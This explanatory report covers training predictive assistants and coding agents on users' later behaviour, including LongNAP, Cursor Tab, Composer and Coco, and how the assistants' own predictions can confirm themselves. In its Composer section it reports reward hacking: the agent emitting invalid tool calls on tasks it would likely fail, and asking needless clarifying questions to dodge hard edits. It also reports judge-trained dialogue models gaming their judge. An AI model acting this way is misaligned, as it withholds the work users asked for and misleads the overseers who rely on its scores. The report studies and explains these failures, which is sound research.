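# Training predictive assistants on what users do next, and how their predictions can confirm themselves

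## What does it mean to train an assistant on what its user does next?

A predictive assistant is a system that predicts a person's next actions and uses the predictions to suggest, prepare or carry out actions. A simple example is a phone keyboard that offers the next word. A more ambitious one is a desktop agent that predicts its user will answer a certain email and drafts the reply before anyone asks. These assistants both predict and act, but *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of such systems, separates the two abilities. It uses "predictive" for software that estimates what will happen and "proactive" for software that also decides whether to step in.

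One way to train a predictive assistant is to have it predict what the user will do next, then score the prediction using what the user does. Nobody has to label the data, because the user's ordinary behaviour provides the score. But if the user saw the prediction or the assistant acted on it, the assistant may have partly caused the behaviour used to score the prediction.

The running example in this report is Ana, who sometimes writes up her notes after a meeting and sometimes clears her email. An assistant on her computer predicts which she will do. If it predicts notes, it can open a document with the meeting's title and attendees filled in. If it predicts email, it can bring her inbox to the front. It can also record its prediction without acting on it. Some days Ana knows what she will do next when she leaves the meeting, and other days she hasn't decided.

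### From Lumière to agents that watch a screen

The idea is older than language models. Microsoft researchers began the Lumière project in 1993, and *The Lumière Project*, a 1998 conference paper by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program. The prototype used a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities, to infer which of about 40 problems a user might have from actions such as pausing after a burst of activity, wandering through menus or undoing a command. It separately estimated how likely the user was to want help at that moment, and opened a small help window when this estimate passed a threshold that the user could adjust. Experts supplied the probabilities, and the researchers were still working on learning them from logs of what users did.

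A descendant of Lumière shipped in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, the animated character in Microsoft Office '97. The product team left out much of the prototype, including the lasting profile of each user's competence and the ability to offer help based on an estimated need. Users saw the system's inferences only when they asked for help.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. The last is that the software should keep learning about the user by observing. The paper's test case, LookOut, was a small, early example of training on what the user does next. It read each email its user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. LookOut started with about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant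 to scheduling, and then collected more examples by itself. If the user opened a calendar or scheduling tool within a fixed time of reading a message, LookOut labeled that message as relevant.

Predictive keyboards and recommender systems later made this kind of learning routine. A keyboard can record which suggested words a typist taps, and a recommender of films, products or posts can record what people click and how long they spend on it. Both work within a narrow range of outcomes, either a word from a vocabulary or an item from a catalogue.

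Language models removed that restriction because a model that reads screenshots can describe a predicted action in ordinary words. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model, LongNAP, to do this from recordings of people's phone use. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a desktop agent that learns from its user's reactions when to offer help.

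Commercial products have moved the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History, an optional feature of its Mac app that logs clicks, typing and switches between applications and turns them into written memories. International Business Times Australia reported in *OpenAI's New Computer History Feature* that the feature can identify repetitive work that a user might automate, and that OpenAI does not use the data to train its models. A month later, in *Introducing dots*, OpenAI announced always-on agents called dots. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI's Dots explained* that a dot with no task does research in the background through the user's connected apps, but cannot send messages or change anything in that mode.

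### The terms of the training

A user model is whatever the assistant has learned about one person and uses to predict them. It can be held in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or in a memory, which is a store the model consults, often plain text. Computer History illustrates why it helps to separate the two. Ana's assistant might keep a note in memory that she usually writes things up after client meetings, and she could read, correct or delete that note. Training might instead have shifted the weights so that "notes" becomes more probable after client meetings, which leaves no sentence for her to inspect. Many systems use both.

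The assistant's policy is the rule that determines its output from what it observes. For a language model the rule is probabilistic, so after a given meeting it might usually predict "notes" and sometimes "email". LongNAP's policy outputs predicted actions, while Coco's outputs a decision to offer help or stay quiet. An assistant can be good at one of these and poor at the other. For example, Ana's assistant may predict her email sessions perfectly and still interrupt her at the wrong time.

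A reward is a number that training is designed to increase. In a policy gradient method, the system samples outputs from the policy, gives each a reward, and adjusts the weights so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely. Suppose the assistant samples several predictions at the end of a meeting, some saying "notes" and some "email", and Ana then writes up her notes. The "notes" predictions score above average, so the update makes "notes" somewhat more likely the next time a similar meeting ends. Over many meetings, these updates produce a policy that reflects her habits.

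This procedure doesn't require knowing why Ana wrote her notes. The reward can come from any source that yields a number, so the method works with a language model's free text and with a person whose behaviour nobody can write down as an equation. For the same reason, the procedure doesn't distinguish a prediction that anticipated her choice from one that prompted it, unless whoever designs the reward builds that distinction in.

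Basic policy gradient methods also need on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated, because the update compares the current policy's outputs with that policy's own average. An older version would have made a different mix of predictions, so using its data would skew the update. A developer can partly correct for this, but the correction becomes less reliable as the difference between the two versions grows.

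Implicit feedback is evidence about an assistant's output that comes from the user's ordinary behaviour, such as accepting, ignoring, editing or undoing it, rather than from a rating. A delayed reward arrives some time after the output it applies to. Delay makes it harder to keep training data on-policy. If a reward takes a week to arrive, the developer must either leave the model unchanged for that week or update it and then train the new version on the old version's outputs.

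### Three things that later behaviour can mean

"What the user does next" covers at least three different signals, and they can disagree about the same prediction.

**The user does what the assistant predicted.** Here the score measures how well the prediction matches what the user did. It can be calculated once the period the prediction covers has passed, which takes a moment for the next word and perhaps a few minutes for the next several actions on a phone. Someone has to choose the length of that period, and the choice affects which prediction counts as correct. If Ana replies to one urgent message and then spends half an hour on her notes, a short window makes "email" the correct prediction and a longer one favours "notes". LookOut had the same difficulty, because its fixed time limit could easily miss a user who read an invitation in the morning and opened the calendar after lunch.

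A match doesn't show whether the user wanted help with the action, or whether the action was a good one. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator. A model can correctly predict that the person will procrastinate, but an assistant that then makes procrastinating easier doesn't help them. A failed match is ambiguous too, because Ana may have been about to start on her notes when the phone rang.

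**The user accepts or rejects a suggestion.** This signal usually arrives within seconds, which makes it attractive for training. The code editor Cursor learns from whether programmers take or ignore its suggested edits. But the response depends on the offer as much as on the prediction behind it. Ana may dismiss the notes document because she wanted to clear her email, because she prefers paper, or because the window covered something she was reading. A lack of response is even harder to interpret. LookOut users could decline by closing the message or saying "go away". If they did neither, LookOut waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the request was, then apologised and withdrew.

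Reactions also provide no information about the moments when the assistant kept quiet. Shao and colleagues point out that an agent trained on reactions alone may gradually offer less, and so receive fewer reactions to learn from. Coco therefore also searches the record for occasions when help would have been useful. Acceptance also tells us little about what came of a suggestion, since a person can accept one to see what it is.

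**The user keeps or undoes the result of a suggestion.** This signal can arrive within a second, as when someone presses "undo", or take weeks. Horvitz and colleagues treated quick reversals, such as opening a dialogue box and soon closing it without using it, as one sign that a user was having difficulty. Over a longer period, the signal might be whether Ana's document still exists on Friday and whether she has put anything in it.

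Survival is better evidence than a click that the suggestion was useful, but it can still mislead. Ana may keep the document only because she forgot about it, delete it because it has done its job, or rewrite it because the project changed. There is also no natural point at which to stop waiting, and the longer the wait, the more other events affect the outcome, including other suggestions from the same assistant. Deciding how much of a later reward to assign to each earlier output is called the credit assignment problem.

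One afternoon, the assistant predicts that Ana will work on her notes and opens the document. She clicks to accept, types two lines, then switches to her email and never returns. Whether the prediction matches what she did depends on the length of the time window used to check it. By Friday, the document still holds only those two lines. A developer who wants a single reward has to decide whether the click, the match or the state of the document matters most, and that decision determines much of what the assistant will learn to do.

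### Hidden and shown predictions

The meaning of all this evidence also depends on whether each prediction could have affected the behaviour that followed it.

A hidden prediction is logged and later scored, but the user never sees it and the assistant does not act on it. A shown prediction can change what the user does, because the user sees it or the assistant acts on it. A prediction counts as shown even if the assistant acts on it without telling the user. For example, if the assistant moves Ana's inbox to the front of her screen, her email becomes the easiest thing to start on.

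A prediction should be compared with the user's unassisted behaviour, meaning what the user would have done if no prediction had been shown or acted on. When the assistant keeps its prediction hidden and doesn't act on it, Ana's next action is her unassisted behaviour, so a match is evidence that the user model describes her. When the assistant opens the notes document and she then writes notes, she may have been going to write them anyway, or she may have started typing only because the document was in front of her. The log records a correct prediction in both cases. Once the assistant has opened the document, nobody can observe what she would have done if it hadn't.

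A developer can check whether any prediction, hidden or shown, matches what the user does next. The other two signals, acceptance or rejection and the survival of a result, exist only where the assistant has shown something. An assistant that learns only from these two therefore learns entirely from behaviour it could have influenced.

The Lumière researchers ran into the problem before they had built anything, in studies where people made the predictions. At Microsoft's usability laboratory, experts in a separate room watched a user's Excel screen and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor beside the user. The users knew only that an experimental help system was following their work. Even when the advice was wrong, they often took it seriously and tried the features it described. The experts took this as proof that they had guessed the user's goal correctly. Horvitz and colleagues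 call this "false confirmation" and report that it encouraged the experts to keep giving misleading advice. They don't say how often it happened. With practice the experts became more cautious, phrasing advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and breaking it into small steps. An automated assistant trained on such episodes can likewise count the actions its advice prompted as confirmation of its guess, with no expert there to grow suspicious, which is the basic form of a self-confirming feedback loop.

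Suggestions would hardly be worth making if they never changed what anyone did, and Ana may be glad of the document on the days when she had no plan. But a developer who counts her note-writing on those days as evidence that she is "a person who writes notes after meetings" is mistaking an effect of the suggestion for a fact about Ana.

Nor can the developer fix this by comparing how often shown and hidden predictions come true, because assistants do not choose at random which ones to show. LookOut's rule for acting makes this easy to see. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the user wants the calendar, *b* the benefit of opening it for a user who does, and *c* the cost of opening it for a user who does not. Acting is better than staying quiet when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which gives a threshold of

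*p*\* = *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If an unwanted intrusion does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, LookOut should act only when *p* is above 0.75. Horvitz added a middle range in which the system asks first, but a question can also influence the user. The user therefore sees the predictions with the highest estimated probability. If the estimates are any good, those predictions will come true more often than the hidden ones even if showing them has no effect.

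LookOut had one safeguard. To learn how long its user liked to spend on a message before turning to the calendar, it stored only cases in which the user had called up the scheduling service directly. Horvitz mentions no such restriction for the labels it used to learn which messages were relevant to scheduling.

Old recordings provide a much stronger guarantee. Shaikh and colleagues trained LongNAP on phone activity from March and April 2021, years before the model existed, so none of its predictions can have reached the people it was predicting. The same researchers have also released a demonstration called SleepWalk, in which a separate agent carries out the actions that LongNAP predicts, so the predictions are no longer hidden from anyone who runs it.

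## How can a model learn by waiting to see what the user does?

LongNAP is the clearest case of training on later behaviour, because its reward depends only on how closely a prediction matches what the user did next. Shaikh and colleagues call its task next action prediction. The model reads descriptions of a user's last 16 events and predicts the next 8. An event is an action described in a few words, such as "snoozes alarm", together with a screenshot if one exists. The descriptions are about as detailed as an instruction to a computer-use agent, which is software that operates a computer for someone.

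An event in the data covers about 15 seconds, so the model sees roughly four minutes of phone use and predicts the next two. The reward arrives after about two minutes of further activity, or later if the user puts the phone down.

### Turning a month of phone use into text

The recordings come from Screenomics, an archive of screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. The researchers chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day from 16 March to 12 April 2021. That gave them 1.9 million screenshots and 1,837 hours of screen time. Average daily use per person ranged from a little over two hours to nearly seven.

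Nobody could label that much by hand, so the researchers built a captioning tool called NAPsack. It discards screenshots that barely differ from the one before, splits the rest into batches of 60, and passes each batch to a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), which writes a caption for each action it finds. NAPsack produced 359,219 captions for the 20 users, which serve both as LongNAP's input and as the record of what each user did next.

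### One step of training

Suppose LongNAP is training on a recording of Ana's computer and reaches the end of a client meeting.

1. The model reads the latest 16 captions and writes a line of reasoning about what Ana may do, such as "client meeting over, may write up notes".
2. A keyword search uses that line as its query and looks through a memory of earlier events and earlier reasoning. It favours recent entries, cutting an entry's score by about 40% for each day of age, and returns up to five that differ from one another.
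3. The model writes a second piece of reasoning that takes the retrieved entries into account. If one of them mentions that Ana usually writes things up after client meetings, the new reasoning can build on it. The model then predicts eight actions.
4. The system samples this whole process until it has four complete attempts.
5. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, acts as judge. It compares all four predictions with the eight actions Ana took and gives each a score from 0 to 1.
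6. A policy gradient update adjusts the model's weights according to these scores.
7. The system saves the reasoning from the best attempt to memory, where later searches can find it.

Shaikh and colleagues call the judge's score a temporal reward because the developer can wait and see whether the user does what the model predicted.

Training required a policy gradient because the recording contains no correct search query for the model to imitate. There is also no direct way to calculate how a small change in the weights would alter the score when a keyword search lies in between. A policy gradient needs only the final score, and it adjusts the query, the reasoning and the prediction together. Over training, the queries shrank to about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and began to resemble what a person would type into a search box, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube".

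The model works through each recording in chronological order, so its memory builds up as it would in use. The researchers empty the memory after each pass. During training, they also randomly withhold or reorder some of the search results. They found that this kept the model from collapsing when it restarted with an empty memory.

### How four scores become an update

The update uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from the 2024 paper on the DeepSeekMath model. GRPO converts each score into an advantage, which measures how well an attempt did compared with the others made at the same moment. The standard formula, as *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives it, is

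*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*,

where *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, *m* is the mean of the group's scores, and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose Ana wrote up her notes and the judge scored four attempts as follows. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.19.

| Attempt | Predicted activity | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the notes document and types | 0.60 | +1.60 |
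| 2 | Answers several emails, then opens the notes | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | Stays in her inbox | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| 4 | Watches a video | 0.10 | −1.07 |

The update makes attempt 1 more likely and attempts 3 and 4 less likely, and it doesn't push attempt 2 in either direction. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so if attempt 1 reached the right answer through poor reasoning, the update reinforces that reasoning too.

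If the judge had given scores half as high (0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), the advantages would have been the same. GRPO only compares the attempts with each other, so the best of four bad guesses gets as strong a push as the best of four good ones. If all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from that moment. Four is a small group, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on this family of methods, notes that the estimate's usefulness depends on the size of the group and on how much its rewards differ.

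The comparison also depends on all four attempts having the same future. With a recording they always do, because none of the attempts affected what Ana did.

### What the tests found

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a separate model for each of the 20 people on the first two weeks of that person's recordings. They used the third week to choose the best version of each model and the fourth for the final test. All the models started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model.

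The simplest alternatives were models prompted to predict the next eight actions from the recent ones. Some also received relevant past actions found by a search. The remaining alternative was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the captions that came next. The judge scored every method, and two of the researchers separately compared 300 pairs of predictions, choosing the one in each pair that was closer to what the person did.

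| Method | Judge's score | Wins in human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted | 0.18 | 33% |
| Qwen, prompted with retrieved actions | 0.20 | 45% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted | 0.26 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted with retrieved actions | 0.27 | 58.5% |
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79% |

LongNAP scored highest for all 20 people, with scores from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two people for whom it scored 0.46 used their phone almost entirely for online surveys. Almost any method can easily predict someone who does the same thing every day, and LongNAP's lead for this person was small. Fine-tuning scored 0.40 and Gemini scored 0.42.

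An average of 0.38 is still low. At a score of 0.5, the predicted and actual sequences share the same main activities but differ in some details or in order. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions reached that level. When the researchers drew 20 predictions for each moment, at least one reached it in 36.3% of cases. They also measured the model's confidence by how closely the 20 predictions agreed. Predictions were more accurate when confidence was higher, but even at the most confident tenth of moments, only 25.9% reached 0.5, compared with 10.3% at low confidence.

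LongNAP did worse on people it wasn't trained on. A single model trained on ten people and tested on five others scored about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini with retrieved actions. It beat Gemini on three of the five and tied on the other two. Models trained individually on those same five people averaged 0.38, so most of what LongNAP learns in two weeks seems to be about the particular person.

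### Why reward may beat imitation

Fine-tuning and LongNAP learned from the same captions. One likely reason for the gap between 0.21 and 0.38 is that fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact words in the next caption. If the caption is "opens notes document", fine-tuning gives no credit to "starts writing up the meeting", whereas a judge can reward both because they are nearly the same for an assistant's purposes. With eight actions to predict and thousands of possibilities for each, fine-tuning may use much of its training on details of phrasing that don't matter.

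Some of the gain may not come from a better understanding of the user. The researchers sampled from every model at a temperature of 1.0, so each model produced outputs with the probabilities it assigned to them. Suppose Ana writes notes after 60% of meetings and clears her email after the other 40%, with nothing to show which it will be. A perfect imitator predicts notes 60% of the time and email 40% of the time, so it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model trained for reward does better by always predicting notes, which is right 60% of the time. Both models have learned the same facts about Ana, but the second scores higher because it never predicts email. A developer who looked only at its outputs might conclude that Ana never clears her email after a meeting.

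The researchers also removed parts of LongNAP one at a time and retrained it for five of the users. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 without the written reasoning, to 0.32 without the memory search, and to 0.34 with the training data in shuffled order. All three versions still scored well above fine-tuning, which averaged about 0.20 for the same users. That suggests the reward accounts for much of the improvement. But the researchers didn't test a version that keeps the reasoning and memory and replaces the reward with imitation, so the experiment can't fully separate the reward's effect from theirs.

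Retrieval seems to help much more when a model has been trained to use it. Adding retrieved actions to Gemini's prompt raised its score by only 0.01. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) later found something similar with *NextMe-800*, a benchmark built from 126 days of one volunteer's daily life, recorded through camera glasses. They tested how well existing models could predict what came next, and a system that could search the volunteer's earlier history did no better than the best models that saw only the last 50 events.

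The main evidence against judge-based rewards comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), whose first author also worked on LongNAP. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. One version learned from a judge's scores, using GRPO, and another learned to imitate the real replies. The judge-trained models earned steadily higher scores but got worse at predicting the real reply. The average log-probability they gave it (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model reasoned before answering. Imitation raised it to −1.72. When people chose between a model's reply and the real one, they picked the imitating model's reply 47% of the time and never picked a judge-trained model's. The judge-trained models had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies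 that the judge scored highly.

That result is the opposite of LongNAP's, and several differences could explain it. The judge in the dialogue study was the same small model being trained, while LongNAP's was a stronger model that was given all four attempts together. Style also matters when imitating a person's replies, but not when predicting an action such as "opens notes". Still, exploiting the judge, known as reward hacking, gets worse as training goes on. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that it could appear in longer runs, and their budget ran out while LongNAP's validation scores were still rising.

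Gandhi and colleagues also tested a way to train reasoning without a judge. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability it then assigns to what the person actually said. This method produced the best results in their study, with an average log-probability of −1.24. Ana's assistant could similarly be rewarded for reasoning that makes "opens notes" more probable on the days when she opens them. This would also preserve the 60/40 split, because a near-certain prediction of notes would earn a very low reward on the email days. But it would bring back the problem of exact wording, and nobody has reported trying it on LongNAP's data.

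### What the judge and the captions can get wrong

LongNAP was trained on scores from the same judge that later ranked it against other methods, which gives it an advantage over them. The human comparisons are therefore important, and they support its lead. But the people ranked fine-tuning last, while the judge ranked it slightly above both prompted versions of Qwen. Two of the system's developers made the human comparisons, so an independent check would be useful.

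The judge can also be strict about details that matter little to an assistant. In one of the paper's examples, a person looking for a home clicked on eight property markers on a map, one after another. The model predicted that they would browse listings and markers on the same kind of map. The judge gave this prediction a score of 0.20, although it would have been good enough for an assistant helping with house-hunting.

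Shaikh and colleagues preferred a language-model judge to automatic measures of text similarity because its scores looked more useful to them. Meng and colleagues tested that choice by asking people to rank candidate descriptions by how close each was to a real action. A similarity measure based on embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, agreed with the human rankings 93% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed 91% of the time. Their test used single actions, and some of the candidates were deliberate rewrites of the right answer. LongNAP's judge must compare sequences of eight actions, which is harder. On this evidence, a language-model judge is reasonably accurate but not clearly better than the embedding measure, which is cheaper and more repeatable.

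A more serious gap is that LongNAP has no trivial baseline to compare against. People tend to carry on with what they are doing, and Meng and colleagues measured how well a predictor could do by relying on that alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, repeating the last ten actions as the prediction for the next ten scored 0.14. The best model scored 0.19, even with three tries at each prediction. For labels from screen recordings, *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) used another simple predictor, a Markov model that predicts the next action from the current one alone. LongNAP's published comparisons include neither, so it is unclear how much of its 0.38 comes from predicting that people will repeat their recent actions. None of this later work reruns LongNAP.

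The captions are also imperfect. To check NAPsack, the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions at a computer and compared its captions with 354 that they had corrected by hand. NAPsack's captions scored 0.70 for similarity when it had a log of keystrokes and mouse movements, and 0.60 when it didn't. The phone archive has no such log. The hand-corrected captions also started out as NAPsack's own best outputs, which may have inflated the scores.

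Random errors of this kind mostly add noise. Consistent errors do more harm because the same captions supply both the model's input and the answer it must match. If the captioning model always mistook Ana's notes app for her email, LongNAP would learn to predict that she opens her email after meetings. The judge would reward that prediction because it compares the prediction with the caption, not with what was on the screen. An assistant acting on the prediction would then open the wrong program, even though the model had scored well in training.

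### When the model is running

The recordings predate LongNAP, so it did not influence the behaviour used for any of these scores. But notifications and recommendation feeds presumably influenced these 20 people in 2021, as they do most phone users, and a model trained on the recordings learns those effects as part of each person's habits.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a version called powerNAP that learns while the person works. NAPsack continuously captions the user's activity and adds the captions to a queue. LongNAP trains on each stretch once, and the system then discards the data. The system never empties the memory, so the model's reasoning about the user accumulates. Continuous training is meant to keep the model up to date as the user's work and habits change, but the model may also adjust to a passing phase. Shao and colleagues, whose assistant Coco also adapts continuously,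 warn about this risk and recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and reset what such a system has learned.

Training from a queue avoids the conflict between delayed rewards and on-policy data, as long as the predictions stay hidden from the user. By the time a stretch of activity reaches the front of the queue, both the 16 events and the 8 that followed have been recorded. The current version of the model can then make its four attempts a few minutes late and have them scored immediately, so the update doesn't need predictions from older versions.

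Showing a prediction breaks this arrangement. If the assistant acts on attempt 1 and opens the notes document, the system can still score all four attempts against what Ana does, but attempt 1 has now affected the outcome and may score highest only because the assistant acted on it.

SleepWalk creates this situation by having a computer-use agent carry out LongNAP's predictions. If it ran alongside powerNAP, a prediction could confirm itself through both the agent's actions and the saved reasoning. The researchers released SleepWalk and powerNAP as demonstrations, without accuracy results for either, so the 0.38 does not measure how well LongNAP would predict the actions of a person it was also influencing.

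The existing figures give a rough idea of when acting would be worthwhile. The 25.9% success rate among LongNAP's most confident predictions can serve as a generous estimate of the probability that an action is welcome. By the rule Horvitz used for LookOut, acting then makes sense only if the harm from an unwanted action is less than about 35% of the benefit from a welcome one. Opening a document that Ana can close with one click might meet that condition, but sending an email in her name almost certainly would not.

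## How are reactions to suggestions turned into reward?

LongNAP's training doesn't reflect whether anyone wanted a prediction, because the people in its recordings never saw one. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 instead show their output to users and turn the users' reactions into a training signal. They differ in which reactions they count as good and in how they treat a lack of reaction.

Two of the four training methods come from the code editor Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Its engineers described both methods under the old name.

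### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab is the part of Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company turned those key presses into reward.

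A better model can only partly solve the problem of unwanted suggestions, because the code sometimes doesn't determine what the programmer will do next. In those cases, the editor should show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar, who examined Copilot's internals in 2022, found a small statistical model that scored each moment using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to suggest nothing, since it already represents the code in far more detail.

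In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance, *p*, is above 0.25, so a policy that maximises reward will show a suggestion above that threshold and otherwise show nothing. A developer who prefers another threshold *t* can set the reward to 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection, which makes the expected reward *p* − *t*.

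Horvitz's threshold for LookOut, *c* / (*b* + *c*), is also 25% when the benefit *b* is 0.75 and the penalty *c* is 0.25. In both systems the developer decides how bad an unwanted suggestion is compared with a welcome one, and here an unwanted suggestion is a third as bad as a welcome one is good. But LookOut calculated a probability and compared it with the threshold, while Tab never has to output a probability. Jain presumes that the model forms some internal estimate of *p*, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, so the 25% threshold illustrates the method and may not describe the product.

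The same calculation shows why Tab needs fresh data. According to the policy gradient theorem, the change in the weights that most quickly raises the average reward is

∇*J*(θ) = E[ ∇log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*) ].

θ stands for the weights, *s* for the state of the code, *a* for what the model does (a particular suggestion, or none), π for the probability of doing it, and *R* for the reward. ∇log π is the direction to move the weights to make *a* more likely, and the reward sets how far to move them and whether to go along that direction or against it. E is an average over actions that the current policy would take.

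Suppose that at one recurring kind of moment, the model shows its suggestion with probability *q* and otherwise shows nothing. The average reward is *q*(*p* − 0.25), so the correct gradient with respect to *q* is *p* − 0.25. Now suppose the logs come from an older version that showed the suggestion 80% of the time, while the current version shows it 20% of the time. The logs contain four times as many shown suggestions as the current version would produce, so using them in the formula makes the gradient four times too large. The size of the error will differ at other kinds of moment, so the overall update goes in the wrong direction.

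Cursor deals with this by releasing new versions quickly. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. Cursor can do this because a very large number of programmers use it and their reactions come quickly. An assistant that learns from Ana alone might get only a dozen reactions a day.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. If they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, the new model would make 79 suggestions instead, and they would still accept about 30. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49, making it easier to concentrate. But dropping the weakest suggestions would produce the same figures, so they don't show that the model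 got better at predicting edits. Jain gives no details of how Cursor compared the two models.

Programmers can ignore a suggestion and keep typing, so the training needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. Jain doesn't give Cursor's rule. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to similar training with a coding assistant called Continue, does give a rule. The plugin reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This means it also reports a rejection when a programmer is still reading a long suggestion after 10 seconds.

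The model also learns nothing when it shows no suggestion, because that earns a reward of 0, which produces no update in the policy gradient formula. Only accepted and rejected suggestions teach it when to show more or fewer. Once it has almost stopped making a certain kind of suggestion, it collects very little evidence that programmers would now accept it.

### Composer and the outputs that escaped a penalty

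Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A user describes a change, and Composer edits files and runs commands to make it. Unlike Tab, it doesn't guess the user's next action, but Cursor trains it on users' reactions in much the same way, though those reactions take longer to arrive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a simulation can reproduce the computer well but not the person giving the instructions, so they also train on interactions with real users. They collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, convert users' responses into rewards, update the weights, test for regressions, and release the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours. The reward is noisy even with on-policy data, and they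 need large batches to make progress.

Cursor doesn't publish the reward it uses to train Composer, but says that part of it comes from the edits the model makes. It also reports two kinds of user response from an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. With the new version of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

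Because the two versions ran side by side, this is better evidence than a comparison of one month with the next. But the new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have reduced complaints. If the reward includes these same two responses, the gains show that the training did what its designers intended, but not necessarily that the code improved. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and with a five-hour cycle, training that stays on-policy can use only what happens in the first few hours. An edit that the user keeps that day but that causes a fault the following week would count as a success.

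Jackson and colleagues report a flaw in Composer's original training process. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file, and the process discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The update rule is enough to explain this, though Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate. When Composer attempted a hard task and failed, a negative reward made that attempt less likely, but an invalid call led to no update. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, making ordinary failures less likely made invalid calls slightly more likely. The engineers fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and scoring them as failures.

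In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because a reply without an edit could not lose reward for a bad one. Some of those questions were presumably useful. But however many Composer asked, asking another never reduced its reward on balance, and the proportion of replies with edits dropped sharply. The engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

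In both cases an output had escaped a negative score. Under Tab's rewards, a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the model does better with any output that scores 0. Tab is designed to have this incentive, because nobody asked for the suggestion and showing nothing is often right. Composer's users had asked for something, so a neutral score for not doing it gave the model an incentive to evade hard tasks.

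Jackson and colleagues expect real users to limit this kind of reward hacking, because satisfying people who need working code is harder than scoring well on a benchmark. Their own examples only partly support this, since users' annoyance corrects the model only if it affects the reward. Users almost certainly disliked the broken tool calls, but the training process discarded those examples, and the engineers discovered the excess questions through their own monitoring.

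### Coco and the drift to silence

Coco uses a vision-language model on the user's own computer to decide whether to offer help. The model processes several seconds of screen activity at a time, then describes what the user is doing, what they probably want and whether to help. If the answer is yes, a small pop-up summarizes the offer in a few words, and the user can click "Help me with this" to see the rest.

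Coco labels an offer as correct if the user clicks it, and as a mistake if the user dismisses the pop-up or ignores it until it disappears. It also labels a decision not to offer help as a mistake if the user asks for help at that moment. The model then rewrites its mistaken outputs to fit the labels and keeps the correct ones. Coco learns from the resulting examples either by fine-tuning a small set of added weights or by revising a list of up to 50 written rules in the model's prompt. It uses the reactions as labels to imitate and doesn't use a policy gradient.

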